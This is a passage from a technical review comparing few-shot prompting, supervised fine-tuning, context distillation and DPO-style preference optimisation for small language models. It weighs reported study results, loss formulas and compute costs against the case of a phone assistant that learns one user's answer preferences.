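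Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested another explanation by switching off attention heads in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which separately draw information from earlier tokens. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples share, such as "give the opposite of this word".

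Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter by replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes what those heads compute from the specific prompt. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by similar amounts. In larger models, removing function-vector heads lowered it much more than removing induction heads did. Above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

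This could matter for preferences, because a model that relies on copying might reuse the user's words about yeast and miss that all her preferred answers are short. But that is conjecture, because none of the tasks involved a preference. It also applies better to models well below 1 billion parameters than to the phone assistant, whose size is about where function-vector heads take over. The experiment shows which heads the models used, but it doesn't establish that lacking function-vector heads makes small models worse.

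Extra examples may also hurt performance. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites recent findings that too many examples can add noise and dilute the useful ones, especially in smaller models. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports a somewhat similar pattern in Qwen3 models on puzzles using strings of zeros and ones. Accuracy rose overall with more examples, but the smaller models improved unevenly between 4 and 16 examples before gaining steadily from 32 to 128. The phone user's eight pairs fall within that uneven range.

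Adding examples can also make large models perform worse. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five instruct models sort 200 news articles into four topics and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 without examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best without examples, at 0.91, and dropped to 0.64 with two. The study used one fixed set of examples for each prompt length, so a different set might have given different results. Still, these results show why few-shot baselines should be tested with different numbers of examples, whatever the model's size.

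For preferences, a developer could narrow down the explanation by prompting the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama instruct models with either a written description of the user or her eight pairs, and comparing the results. If results with the description also got worse as the models shrank, SFT on short, plain answers would be the more promising remedy.

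## How much data and computation each method needs

In Bornschein and colleagues' test, prompting beat SFT with 30 examples but lost to it with about 150. Every task in that test had a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. They gave both methods the same kind of examples and varied the number from 3 to 4,000.

### From 3 examples to 4,000

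Zhao and colleagues drew examples at random from SkillMix and scored the models on MT-Bench. Prompts could hold about 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, while supervised fine-tuning used up to the full 4,000. They repeated each training run with five random seeds for Mistral and three for Llama.

On Mistral-7B, the two methods had almost the same first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, after which SFT scored higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher from 3 to 30 examples. SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples, roughly a hundred times as many, to match the best score that prompting reached with 20 to 30. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in the prompt matched SFT on 5,000, an even larger ratio.

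SFT scored higher than few-shot prompting on the second turn throughout, on both models, although both methods used single-question examples. Part of this lead comes from the design of the test, since putting two-turn examples in the prompt raises second-turn scores.

Few-shot prompting needs little data partly because the first example produces much of the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2.0, one random SkillMix example raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 2.9% to 12.0%, and ten examples raised it to 14.9%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3.0% to 8.7% with one example and to 15.1% with ten. Neither model gained much from more than ten examples.

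Both methods did significantly worse on both models when Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with random examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger and less carefully built collection. For SFT, the drop was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral-7B, which suggests that a stronger base model can partly make up for weaker training data.

The figure of 2,000 to 4,000 examples for Llama may overstate how much data SFT needs. With up to 300 examples, training ran for six passes at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so three examples in batches of two gave at most 12 small updates. With 1,000 or more examples, training ran for 15 passes in much larger batches, so some of the later improvement may come from longer training. More passes over a small dataset might have helped SFT catch up with fewer examples.

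SFT on just three examples changed Mistral-7B more than a URIAL prompt did. Zhao and colleagues compared each adapted version of the model with the base model, token by token, on 25 SkillMix answers. With the URIAL prompt, the predicted probabilities differed noticeably for only the first few tokens. After SFT on three examples, they differed throughout the answer, and after SFT on 4,000 examples, they differed more. An adapter trained on very few answers can therefore affect much more of the model's behaviour than its developer intended.

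Both models in this test were base models. For the instruct version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL lowered the first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.58 and the second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48, and adding SkillMix examples didn't help either. The phone user's examples only have to convey her taste, which MT-Bench doesn't measure.

### Earlier comparisons

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions before this test. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a prompt of 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words long, to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. They found that prompting could beat fine-tuning when the alignment dataset was very small. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued for SFT on little data after training a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that a model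 learns almost all its abilities in pretraining and that SFT mainly teaches it how to present them. A developer may consider 1,000 examples a small dataset, but a survey group may supply only 15 or 20 answered questions, and the phone user has eight pairs.

Other studies compared prompting a very large model with fine-tuning a small one, for example GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a model with 350 million. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference in size by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. With 16 examples, the two methods had similar accuracy on new items from the same dataset.

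The comparison also used test sets built to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as treating sentences with the same words as if they agree. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, SFT beat prompting on these sets by 9 to 12 percentage points for both sentence datasets. At 2.7 billion parameters and below, the difference was 3 points or less, because neither method did much better than always choosing the more common answer.

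### Equal-data tests on small models

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are not small models, and the equal-data tests described here on models with 3 billion parameters or less use other kinds of task. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) had 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters learn artificial languages from strings of symbols generated by a fixed grammar. A model scored well if it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

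After supervised fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-0.5B scored at least 0.75, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B scored between 0.6 and 0.75, and Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6. A model's family therefore mattered more than its size in few-shot prompting.

Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst models at learning these languages from a prompt, yet prompting beat SFT on the same model in Zhao and colleagues' test. The different tasks may explain the different results. Ghosh and colleagues found that prompting did worst when the strings used tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining, while SFT was much less affected. Prompting seems to work best when the examples resemble something the model already knows. Short, plain answers are common in ordinary text, so the phone user's preference should be easier to convey in a prompt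 than an invented grammar.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared the methods on small Llama 3.2 models and more familiar tasks. These are the accuracies on new questions:

| Task | Model | Examples | Prompting | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 1B base | 8 | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| Financial sentiment | 1B base | 8 | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Film-review sentiment | 1B base | 8 | 77.0% | 53.5% |
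| Science, multiple choice | 3B base | 8 | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| School mathematics | 1B Instruct | 4 | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| Science, written answers | 1B Instruct | 4 | 10.0% | 6.3% |

SFT did better on three of the four tasks with one-word answers, though its lead in multiple-choice science was smaller than the variation between runs. Prompting did better on both tasks that required longer answers, which are closer to an assistant's work. The comparison also somewhat favored SFT. It could train for up to 50 epochs, the table shows results for the best of three learning rates, and training used extra examples, half as many as in the training set, to decide when to stop. Someone with only eight pairs would have to set some of them aside for that purpose.

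### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

If prompting works better with few examples but makes every query longer, a developer can train the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Askell and colleagues introduced this as context distillation. For a fixed prompt $C$ and ordinary text $X$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their predictions are. The loss is zero when the new model without the prompt predicts the same as the old model with it.

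SFT on the prompt's own text has a different effect from context distillation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to count, but it doesn't treat a new text as a continuation of the list, so it doesn't start at 64. Similarly, SFT on a prompt full of conversations teaches a model to write similar conversations, whereas context distillation teaches it to answer as it would with those conversations in its prompt.

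Askell and colleagues used a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions for $X$. On about 200 questions that asked the model to choose the better of two responses, distillation worked about as well as the prompt and better than SFT on the prompt's text. Adding two conversations back to the prompt removed most of its advantage over SFT. People who talked to the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time.

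Their smaller models had another advantage, because all sizes learned from the predictions of the prompted 52-billion-parameter model. The original prompt seemed to confuse small models, which wrote worse Python code with it, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code. A small model trained only on its own prompted predictions would therefore learn the effects of that confusion.

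The phone assistant could use the same method without more data from the user. It would answer a set of ordinary questions with her eight pairs in the prompt, record its predictions, and train an adapter to reproduce them without the pairs. But if it had wrongly learned from the pairs to write about baking, the adapter would learn the same mistake.

IA2, short for ICL Activation Alignment, copies the model's internal computations as well as its answers. Mishra and colleagues found that prompting and SFT on the same examples produce different outputs from the attention layers, especially in the middle of the network. Their method has three steps:

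1. For each training example, place the other examples in the prompt, let the model answer, and record the attention outputs for each token of the answer.
2. Remove the examples and train a LoRA adapter until the attention outputs are close to the recorded ones.
3. Continue with ordinary SFT on the correct answers.

This raised the 1B model's accuracy on film reviews from 53.5% with SFT alone to 90.4%, compared with 77.0% for prompting. Accuracy also rose from 69.0% to 76.6% on financial sentiment and from 70.6% to 82.4% on multiple-choice science, but fell slightly on news topics. On tasks with longer answers, it rose from 22.8% to 31.5% in mathematics, still below prompting, and from 6.3% to 12.0% in written science answers, slightly above prompting.

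Some of these results varied greatly between sets of examples. Accuracy on financial sentiment, for instance, had a standard deviation of 11 points across five runs. Across all the tasks with longer answers, IA2's advantage over SFT was statistically significant with two, four and eight examples, but not with 16.

A simpler method than IA2 may work nearly as well for long answers. Mishra and colleagues also trained the 1B Instruct model on its own prompted answers, matching the probabilities of all possible tokens rather than only the chosen token. This is close to context distillation. With four examples, the model trained this way solved 36.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 28.2% for SFT on the same prompted answers and 37.0% for the best version of IA2. On film reviews, however, it reached only 55.9%, compared with 66.9% for that version of IA2. Mishra and colleagues did not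 test either method on user preferences, and a paper that uses one as a baseline should also report plain SFT, because the extra steps make the baseline stronger.

### Counting operations

Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same data but not the same computation, which is hard to equalise because SFT needs more in training and prompting needs more in use. By a common approximation, a model performs 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads and 6 for each token it trains on. This fits the figures for Askell and colleagues' 810-million-parameter model, which took $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train on 400 billion tokens.

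For a model with $N$ parameters, let $P$ be the number of tokens in the prompt and $T$ the number of training tokens, counting repeats. SFT then costs as much as processing the prompt for

$$\frac{6NT}{2NP} = \frac{3T}{P}$$

queries. The model's size cancels out, so the break-even point is the same for a small model as for a large one. The table applies this to a model with 1 billion parameters, a 2,000-token prompt and training examples of 500 tokens each:

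| Work | Tokens | Operations | Equivalent number of prompted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt once | 2,000 | $4 \times 10^{12}$ | 1 |
| SFT on 8 examples, 3 epochs | 12,000 | $7.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 18 |
| SFT on 8 examples, 50 epochs | 200,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 300 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 1.5 million | $9 \times 10^{15}$ | 2,250 |

If the model has to read the whole prompt for every query, few-shot prompting takes 18 queries to use as much computation as three epochs of SFT on eight examples. The phone user's answers are much shorter. Her eight questions and preferred answers total 240 tokens, so even ten epochs of SFT take less computation than reading her 2,240-token prompt of pairs four times. The estimate leaves out the new question and its answer, which both methods must process. It also slightly overstates the computation for LoRA, which doesn't compute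 gradients for the frozen weights.

On a phone that performs $10^{12}$ operations per second, the user would wait 4 seconds before each answer while the phone processed the 2,000-token prompt. Training for three epochs on the eight 500-token examples would take 72 seconds and could run overnight. As with fine-tuning in general, memory is likely to be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

### Caching, adapters and tuning

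Caching greatly reduces the computation that few-shot prompting adds. If the examples always come first and never change, the system can save the vectors that attention computes from them and process only the new question each time. Each new token must still attend to the saved ones. In the 16-layer example model used earlier to explain LoRA, attending to 2,000 saved tokens takes about $2.6 \times 10^8$ operations, compared with roughly $2 \times 10^9$ for the rest of the work on that token. For a question and answer totalling 30 tokens, the cached prompt adds $7.9 \times 10^9$ operations instead of $4 \times 10^{12}$. Three epochs of SFT on the eight 500-token examples would then save computation overall only after about 9,100 queries, or more than two years at ten questions a day.

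The example model saves two vectors of 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, so a 2,000-token prompt takes 262 megabytes of storage at two bytes per number. Many recent models share these vectors between attention heads, and sharing them among groups of four heads would reduce this to 66 megabytes. A LoRA adapter for the same model takes 12 megabytes. For 10,000 users, a server would need 2.6 terabytes for the vectors without this sharing, or 120 gigabytes for the adapters. It could instead store only the text of each user's examples, which takes a few kilobytes per user, and process it again at the start of each conversation.

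Caching also helps when a user's preferences keep changing. When the phone user marks a ninth pair, the system adds it to the end of the saved prompt and processes only the new tokens, whereas an adapter would need another round of training to include the new pair.

Tuning the training settings can take far more computation than the final training run. For each number of examples, Mishra and colleagues trained 15 models per method and task, using three learning rates and five sets of examples. At the full 50 epochs, 15 runs on eight examples would take as much computation as 4,500 uncached prompts. A developer who finds good settings on some users can reuse them for everyone else, which reduces the computation per user, but the reduction is smaller in a paper with only a few test users.

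Searching for a good prompt also takes a lot of computation. To choose one extra example for URIAL, Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates on MT-Bench's 80 questions, which required at least 8,000 answers. With 2,000-token prompts and no caching, processing the prompts would take over three times as much computation as SFT on 1,000 examples. Caching would avoid most of that computation because each candidate's prompt stays the same for all 80 questions.

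Context-conditioned SFT requires computation both to train the model and to use each user's pairs in the prompt. Suppose a developer has eight pairs from each of 10,000 users and trains once on every pair, with the user's other seven pairs in the input. At about 2,000 tokens per input, training takes as much computation as processing 240,000 uncached prompts, or 24 per user. After training, each user's pairs require the same additional prompt processing or cache storage as in few-shot prompting.

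## Supervised fine-tuning against preference optimisation in small models

Preference optimisation takes more computation per pair than SFT because it also trains on the rejected answer. Its benefit is easiest to judge when all users share one preference. The phone assistant's developer could pool the 80,000 pairs from its 10,000 users, ignore who made each choice, and train a single model on what most people prefer.

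### The DPO loss

DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. It assumes that each answer has a reward $r$ and that users choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, goes through the next step. DPO replaces each reward with the expression that also underlies in-context DPO. The part that depends only on the question is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the users' actual choice:

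$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the answer $y$. The difference between the two log-ratios is the margin $h$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

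Take a pair with log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and +1 for the rejected one, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Training has made the preferred answer about 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 2.7 times. The margin is 1, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (2 - 1)\big) = -\log 0.525 \approx 0.644.$$

Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$, so training has raised the predicted probability of the users' choice only from 50% to 52.5%.

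The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model must move from the reference to get a low loss. A predicted probability of 95% requires $\beta h$ to be about 3, so the margin $h$ must be about 30 when $\beta = 0.1$ but only about 3 when $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. Each pair also has less effect as its margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.0475 at a margin of 1 and −0.0047 at a margin of 30.

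### What the rejected answer adds

In the earlier example of a short preferred answer and a long rejected one, the SFT loss improved even though the margin fell to −2. The DPO loss would have risen from 0.693 to 0.798. Raising the log-probabilities of both answers equally does not change the DPO loss, so training has to act on differences between the answers, such as their length.

However, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 give a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.313, but so do log-ratios of −5 and −15. In the second case, training has made the preferred answer about 148 times less probable. The lost probability may have gone to answers that no user judged.

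Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss. With IPO's fixed target for the margin, a pair stops pushing the answers apart once it gets there. ORPO needs no reference model, because it adds a comparison of the two answers to the SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

Here, $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric mean probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. APO controls whether the probability of each answer rises or falls. The APO-zero version raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more.

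Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, give the APO-zero loss as $-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$, where each $r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +5 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one give a loss of −0.245, while −5 and −15 give −0.195. The first loss is lower, so APO-zero favours the case in which the preferred answer has become more probable, whereas DPO gives both cases the same loss.

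### Supervised fine-tuning as baseline and starting point

DPO usually starts from the SFT baseline. It needs a starting model that already writes reasonable answers, because its loss measures only changes from the reference model. A base model that tends to respond to a question with more questions could reach a low DPO loss by making the rejected answers even less probable, and still keep writing questions. SFT first makes answers like the preferred ones likely, and DPO then adjusts their relative probabilities.

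The DPO row of a results table therefore usually includes the effect of extra training, which may account for most of the gain over SFT. Suppose SFT wins 50% of comparisons with some opponent, and SFT followed by DPO wins 56%. If a second round of SFT on the preferred answers would have reached 54%, then the rejected answers and the new loss account for only 2 of the 6 points.

The control is to continue SFT on the preferred answers for as many updates as DPO, or for the same amount of computation. These differ because DPO takes more computation for each preference pair. Under the earlier rule, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token and reading takes 2, so SFT on one answer takes 6 units. DPO trains on two answers and also runs the reference model on both, so it takes 16 units if the answers are equally long, or about 2.7 times as much.

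*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) reports that DPO used 2.1 times as much computation as SFT on GPT-2 and 3.6 times as much on Llama-3.1-8B. An SFT baseline with the same computing budget could therefore make two to four passes through the data for each DPO pass.

### SFT and DPO on GPT-2

Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO. The study appears to be a project for a Stanford course. Its first task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. There were 283,011 question pairs for training and 40,430 for choosing the best version of each model, with these results:

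| Training | SFT epochs | DPO epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 | 0 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 0 | 7 | 89.46% |
| Short SFT, then DPO | 3 | 9 | 89.77% |
| Long SFT, then DPO | 9 | 5 | 90.05% |

DPO after long SFT beat SFT alone by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 questions out of 40,430. Each result comes from one run, and Feng and Yang chose the number of epochs, the DPO learning rate and $\beta$ by their accuracy on these same questions, so the difference is too small to count as evidence that DPO helped. However, a tenth epoch of SFT brought no improvement, so more SFT probably would not have helped.

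DPO without SFT did almost as well, which is unsurprising because the task has only two possible answers. The correct label served as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. If $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two labels, the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$ and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(d - d_{\text{ref}}))$, where $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference in the reference model. The formula printed in the paper omits the reference model, which makes the two losses even more alike. The rejected answer adds no information here because the correct label determines the wrong one. In tasks with free-text answers, a rejected answer can show something that the preferred one does not.

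The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA made more difference than adding DPO did. With SFT alone, full fine-tuning reached 89.87% and LoRA 87.70%. Adding DPO raised these figures to 90.05% and 88.48%, so it helped the LoRA model more but did not close the gap. LoRA also saved no training time on the hardware Feng and Yang used. The amount of data mattered most. SFT with full fine-tuning reached 78.7% with about 2,800 question pairs, 83.9% with ten times as many and 88.7% with the full set.

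The second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with three lines as the prompt and the other eleven as the answer. Shakespeare's own lines were the preferred answer and lines generated by GPT-2 were the rejected one. The score, chrF, measures the overlap in short sequences of characters between the model's lines and the original. Feng and Yang built the pairs in three ways:

| SFT data | DPO data | After SFT | After DPO |
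|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 training sonnets | 97 pairs from the same sonnets | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| Half of the sonnets | 65 pairs from the other half | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| Half of the sonnets | 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts | 41.46 | No gain |

The table includes something close to the missing control. After SFT on half of the sonnets, DPO on the other half raised the score by 0.28 points, while more SFT on that other half raised it by 0.29. These differences are small, since repeated samples from a single SFT model had a standard deviation of 0.28 and the test set held only 12 sonnets. But they provide no evidence that DPO with GPT-2's own lines as the rejected examples improved the model more than further SFT on Shakespeare's sonnets.

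Neither task measures what users prefer, but the results show that too little data or a poorly tuned LoRA adapter can lower an SFT baseline's accuracy by more than DPO is likely to add.

### Half a billion to 3 billion parameters

Dong compared SFT, DPO and distillation on larger models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using 80,000 preference pairs. The models' names are not public. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of an older version of GPT-4.

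| Training | 0.5B: Arena-Hard | 0.5B: MT-Bench | 3B: Arena-Hard | 3B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.1% | 6.89 | 15.3% | 7.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 13.4% | 6.95 | 16.6% | 7.43 |
| Selective-DPO, reference of the same size | 14.5% | 7.04 | 17.9% | 7.54 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 20.3% | 7.12 | 24.7% | 7.67 |
| Selective-DPO, larger reference | 22.5% | 7.34 | 26.9% | 7.93 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.3 points on both models. With 500 questions and independent results, the standard error of such a difference is over 2 points, so both gains could be due to chance. The DPO models were also trained for two more epochs than the SFT models, and Dong did not test SFT with two more epochs.

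Distillation produced much larger gains of 8.2 points on the 0.5B model and 9.4 on the 3B model, both more than three standard errors. In this method, developers train a large teacher model on preferences, then train the small model to match the teacher's outputs and its preferences between answers. The teacher had 10 billion parameters for the 0.5B model and 33 billion for the 3B model.

Selective-DPO, Dong's own method, applies the DPO loss to only the 40% of tokens where a reference model's predictions suggest the most room for improvement. It too gained most when the reference model was much larger than the model in training. The large model's knowledge therefore seems to have helped far more than the rejected answers did. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, plain SFT on answers written by the large model. Han and many others have used strong models' answers as demonstrations, and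 this baseline would show whether the small model needs a preference loss at all.

These scores should be treated with some caution. An MT-Bench score of 6.89 is very high for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, since Mistral-7B-v0.1 averaged 6.67 with URIAL in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Different judges may explain part of the gap, but nobody else can repeat the experiment without knowing which models were used. Dong also chose Selective-DPO's settings partly by testing them on the same two benchmarks. Changing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the smaller model's win rate from 22.5% to 17.9%, a far larger difference than that between SFT and DPO.

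### A 2-point gain within the noise

If DPO adds little, a better loss might help more. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs with each of eight losses. The best result came from APO-hinge-zero, which replaces the smooth curves of APO-zero with penalties that fall linearly to zero at a set point. Pairs beyond that point no longer affect the weights, so training should concentrate on harder pairs.

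GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003:

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |

The new loss beat APO-zero by 2.0 points, or about 16 of the 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 2.4, and the gain is only 0.8 standard errors. A paired test on the same prompts could be more sensitive, but Yao and colleagues do not report one. In such a test, the gain would reach two standard errors only if the judge's verdicts on the two models differed on at most about 65 prompts.

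Chance could also explain the spread across the full set of results. The win rates of the eight trained models and the original range from 31.1% to 36.0%, a spread of 4.9 points. Nine equally good models with independent errors of this size would show a spread of about 5 points on average. Yao and colleagues also found that few pairs got past the set point during training, so the feature meant to make the new loss better rarely took effect.

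DPO raised the ordinary win rate but lowered the length-controlled one. This would be expected if DPO had mainly made the answers longer, although both changes are within the noise. The experiment has no SFT arm, so it can't show whether training on the preferred answers alone would have done as well.

### A study with much larger gains

Feng and Pilanci found a far bigger difference between SFT and DPO. They trained several models with SFT for one epoch on each of four datasets, then applied DPO or ORPO to the results. For Llama 3.2 3B, they report these win rates on Arena-Hard questions, leaving out ties:

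| Dataset | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EduFeedback, conversations between a student and a tutor | 27.8% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| IMDb, film reviews | 21.3% | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| UltraFeedback, answers scored by GPT-4 | 25.6% | 57.9% | 35.3% |
| HelpSteer, answers rated by people | 56.3% | 60.2% | 58.8% |

DPO's win rate against GPT-4 was 32 to 40 points higher than SFT's on three datasets and 4 points higher on HelpSteer. These leads are imprecise because Feng and Pilanci scored each model on about twenty questions per judge. Several of the win rates are exact multiples of 1/17, such as 6/17 and 10/17, and a win rate from 17 comparisons has a standard error of about 12 points. Leads of more than 30 points on three datasets are still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a 3-billion-parameter model would not normally beat GPT-4 two times out of three.

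The SFT baseline also looks weak. In a sample answer, the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B explained what glucose does and then began to write the student's next question. For EduFeedback, the preferred answer in each pair is the tutor's immediate reply, and the rejected one is the tutor's reply to a later question. DPO on such pairs would mostly teach a model to answer the question at hand, which better SFT data or a proper stopping rule might have achieved with less compute. Feng and Pilanci also used LoRA adapters of rank 16 for SFT but ranks up to 256 for DPO. The DPO models could therefore have had up to 16 times as many trainable parameters, as well as extra training.

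Other tests of the same models give a mixed picture:

- On MT-Bench, DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) and GPT-2 scored between 1.0 and 1.7 out of 10 with every method. DPO was below SFT in five of six cases, but models that score this low are barely answering the questions.
- With UltraFeedback, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7.4% to 18.9% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 5.0 to 3.9.
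- A group of 107 people chose between answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On educational questions, they picked the DPO model's answer 28.8% of the time and the SFT model's 16.6%. On film reviews, the figures were 24.8% and 12.4%.

The human study is the best evidence here that preference training improved on this SFT baseline, but it used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the same doubts about the baseline apply. People liked the answers from the fourth version best, which used Feng and Pilanci's own method, COALA. COALA leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts next-token probabilities as the model writes. On Llama 3.2 3B, COALA's win rates were within 5 points of DPO's on all four datasets.

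Hyperparameter tuning may have decided some of the other comparisons. SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, won 0% of its comparisons on two of the four datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. Feng and Pilanci suspect that unsuitable settings caused this. If so, poor settings can also make an SFT baseline perform badly.

Feng and Pilanci also ran the preference methods without an SFT stage. They give no scores for this comparison but write that DPO alone often failed to match SFT on larger models, whereas ORPO depended less on the SFT stage. The ORPO result is consistent with its loss, which already contains an SFT term. The DPO result seems to conflict with the near-tie on GPT-2, but there the model only had to choose between two labels, and a model that has to write whole answers has more to learn from SFT first.

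### Checkpoints from one developer

Researchers could run a better comparison using some models that have already been trained. The model card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, from the research institute Ai2, links to four versions of the same 1-billion-parameter model: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Testing the SFT and DPO versions on the same questions would show what the DPO stage added. Continuing SFT from the SFT version, on the preferred answers from the DPO data, would control for the extra training.

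The choice of benchmarks would also matter. The performance table in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* covers ten, and nearly all measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following or safety. Only AlpacaEval 2.0 measures which of two answers a judge prefers. A change in the average could therefore come almost entirely from skills that have little to do with user preferences.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen's test of DPO on EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct is a comparison of this kind. Like Dong, they found a modest gain (0.18 points) and did not control for extra SFT.

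### Adding retrieved examples to the training

Preference optimisation can also be combined with few-shot prompting. In *Tuning Less, Prompting More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for translation with Llama 2 13B, which they call a smaller model. For each new sentence, their system retrieves the two most similar sentences from the training data, along with a preferred and a rejected translation of each. It puts one of these examples in the prompt before the new sentence.

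The loss has three parts. The first is the SFT loss on the preferred translation. The second compares the preferred and rejected translations as DPO does, but without a reference model. The third is meant to keep the model's predictions similar whichever of the two retrieved examples is in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues scored translations to and from English in five languages with XCOMET, an automatic measure of quality. They also removed parts of the loss one after another. The version with the fewest parts should therefore be context-conditioned SFT, with retrieved examples in place of a user's own. Averaged over all ten directions, the scores were:

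| Training | Retrieved example in the prompt | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 89.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | No | 89.4 |
| CPO, a variant of DPO common in translation research | No | 90.9 |
| SFT loss only | Yes | 90.6 |
| SFT loss and comparison with rejected translations | Yes | 91.5 |
| All three parts | Yes | 92.1 |

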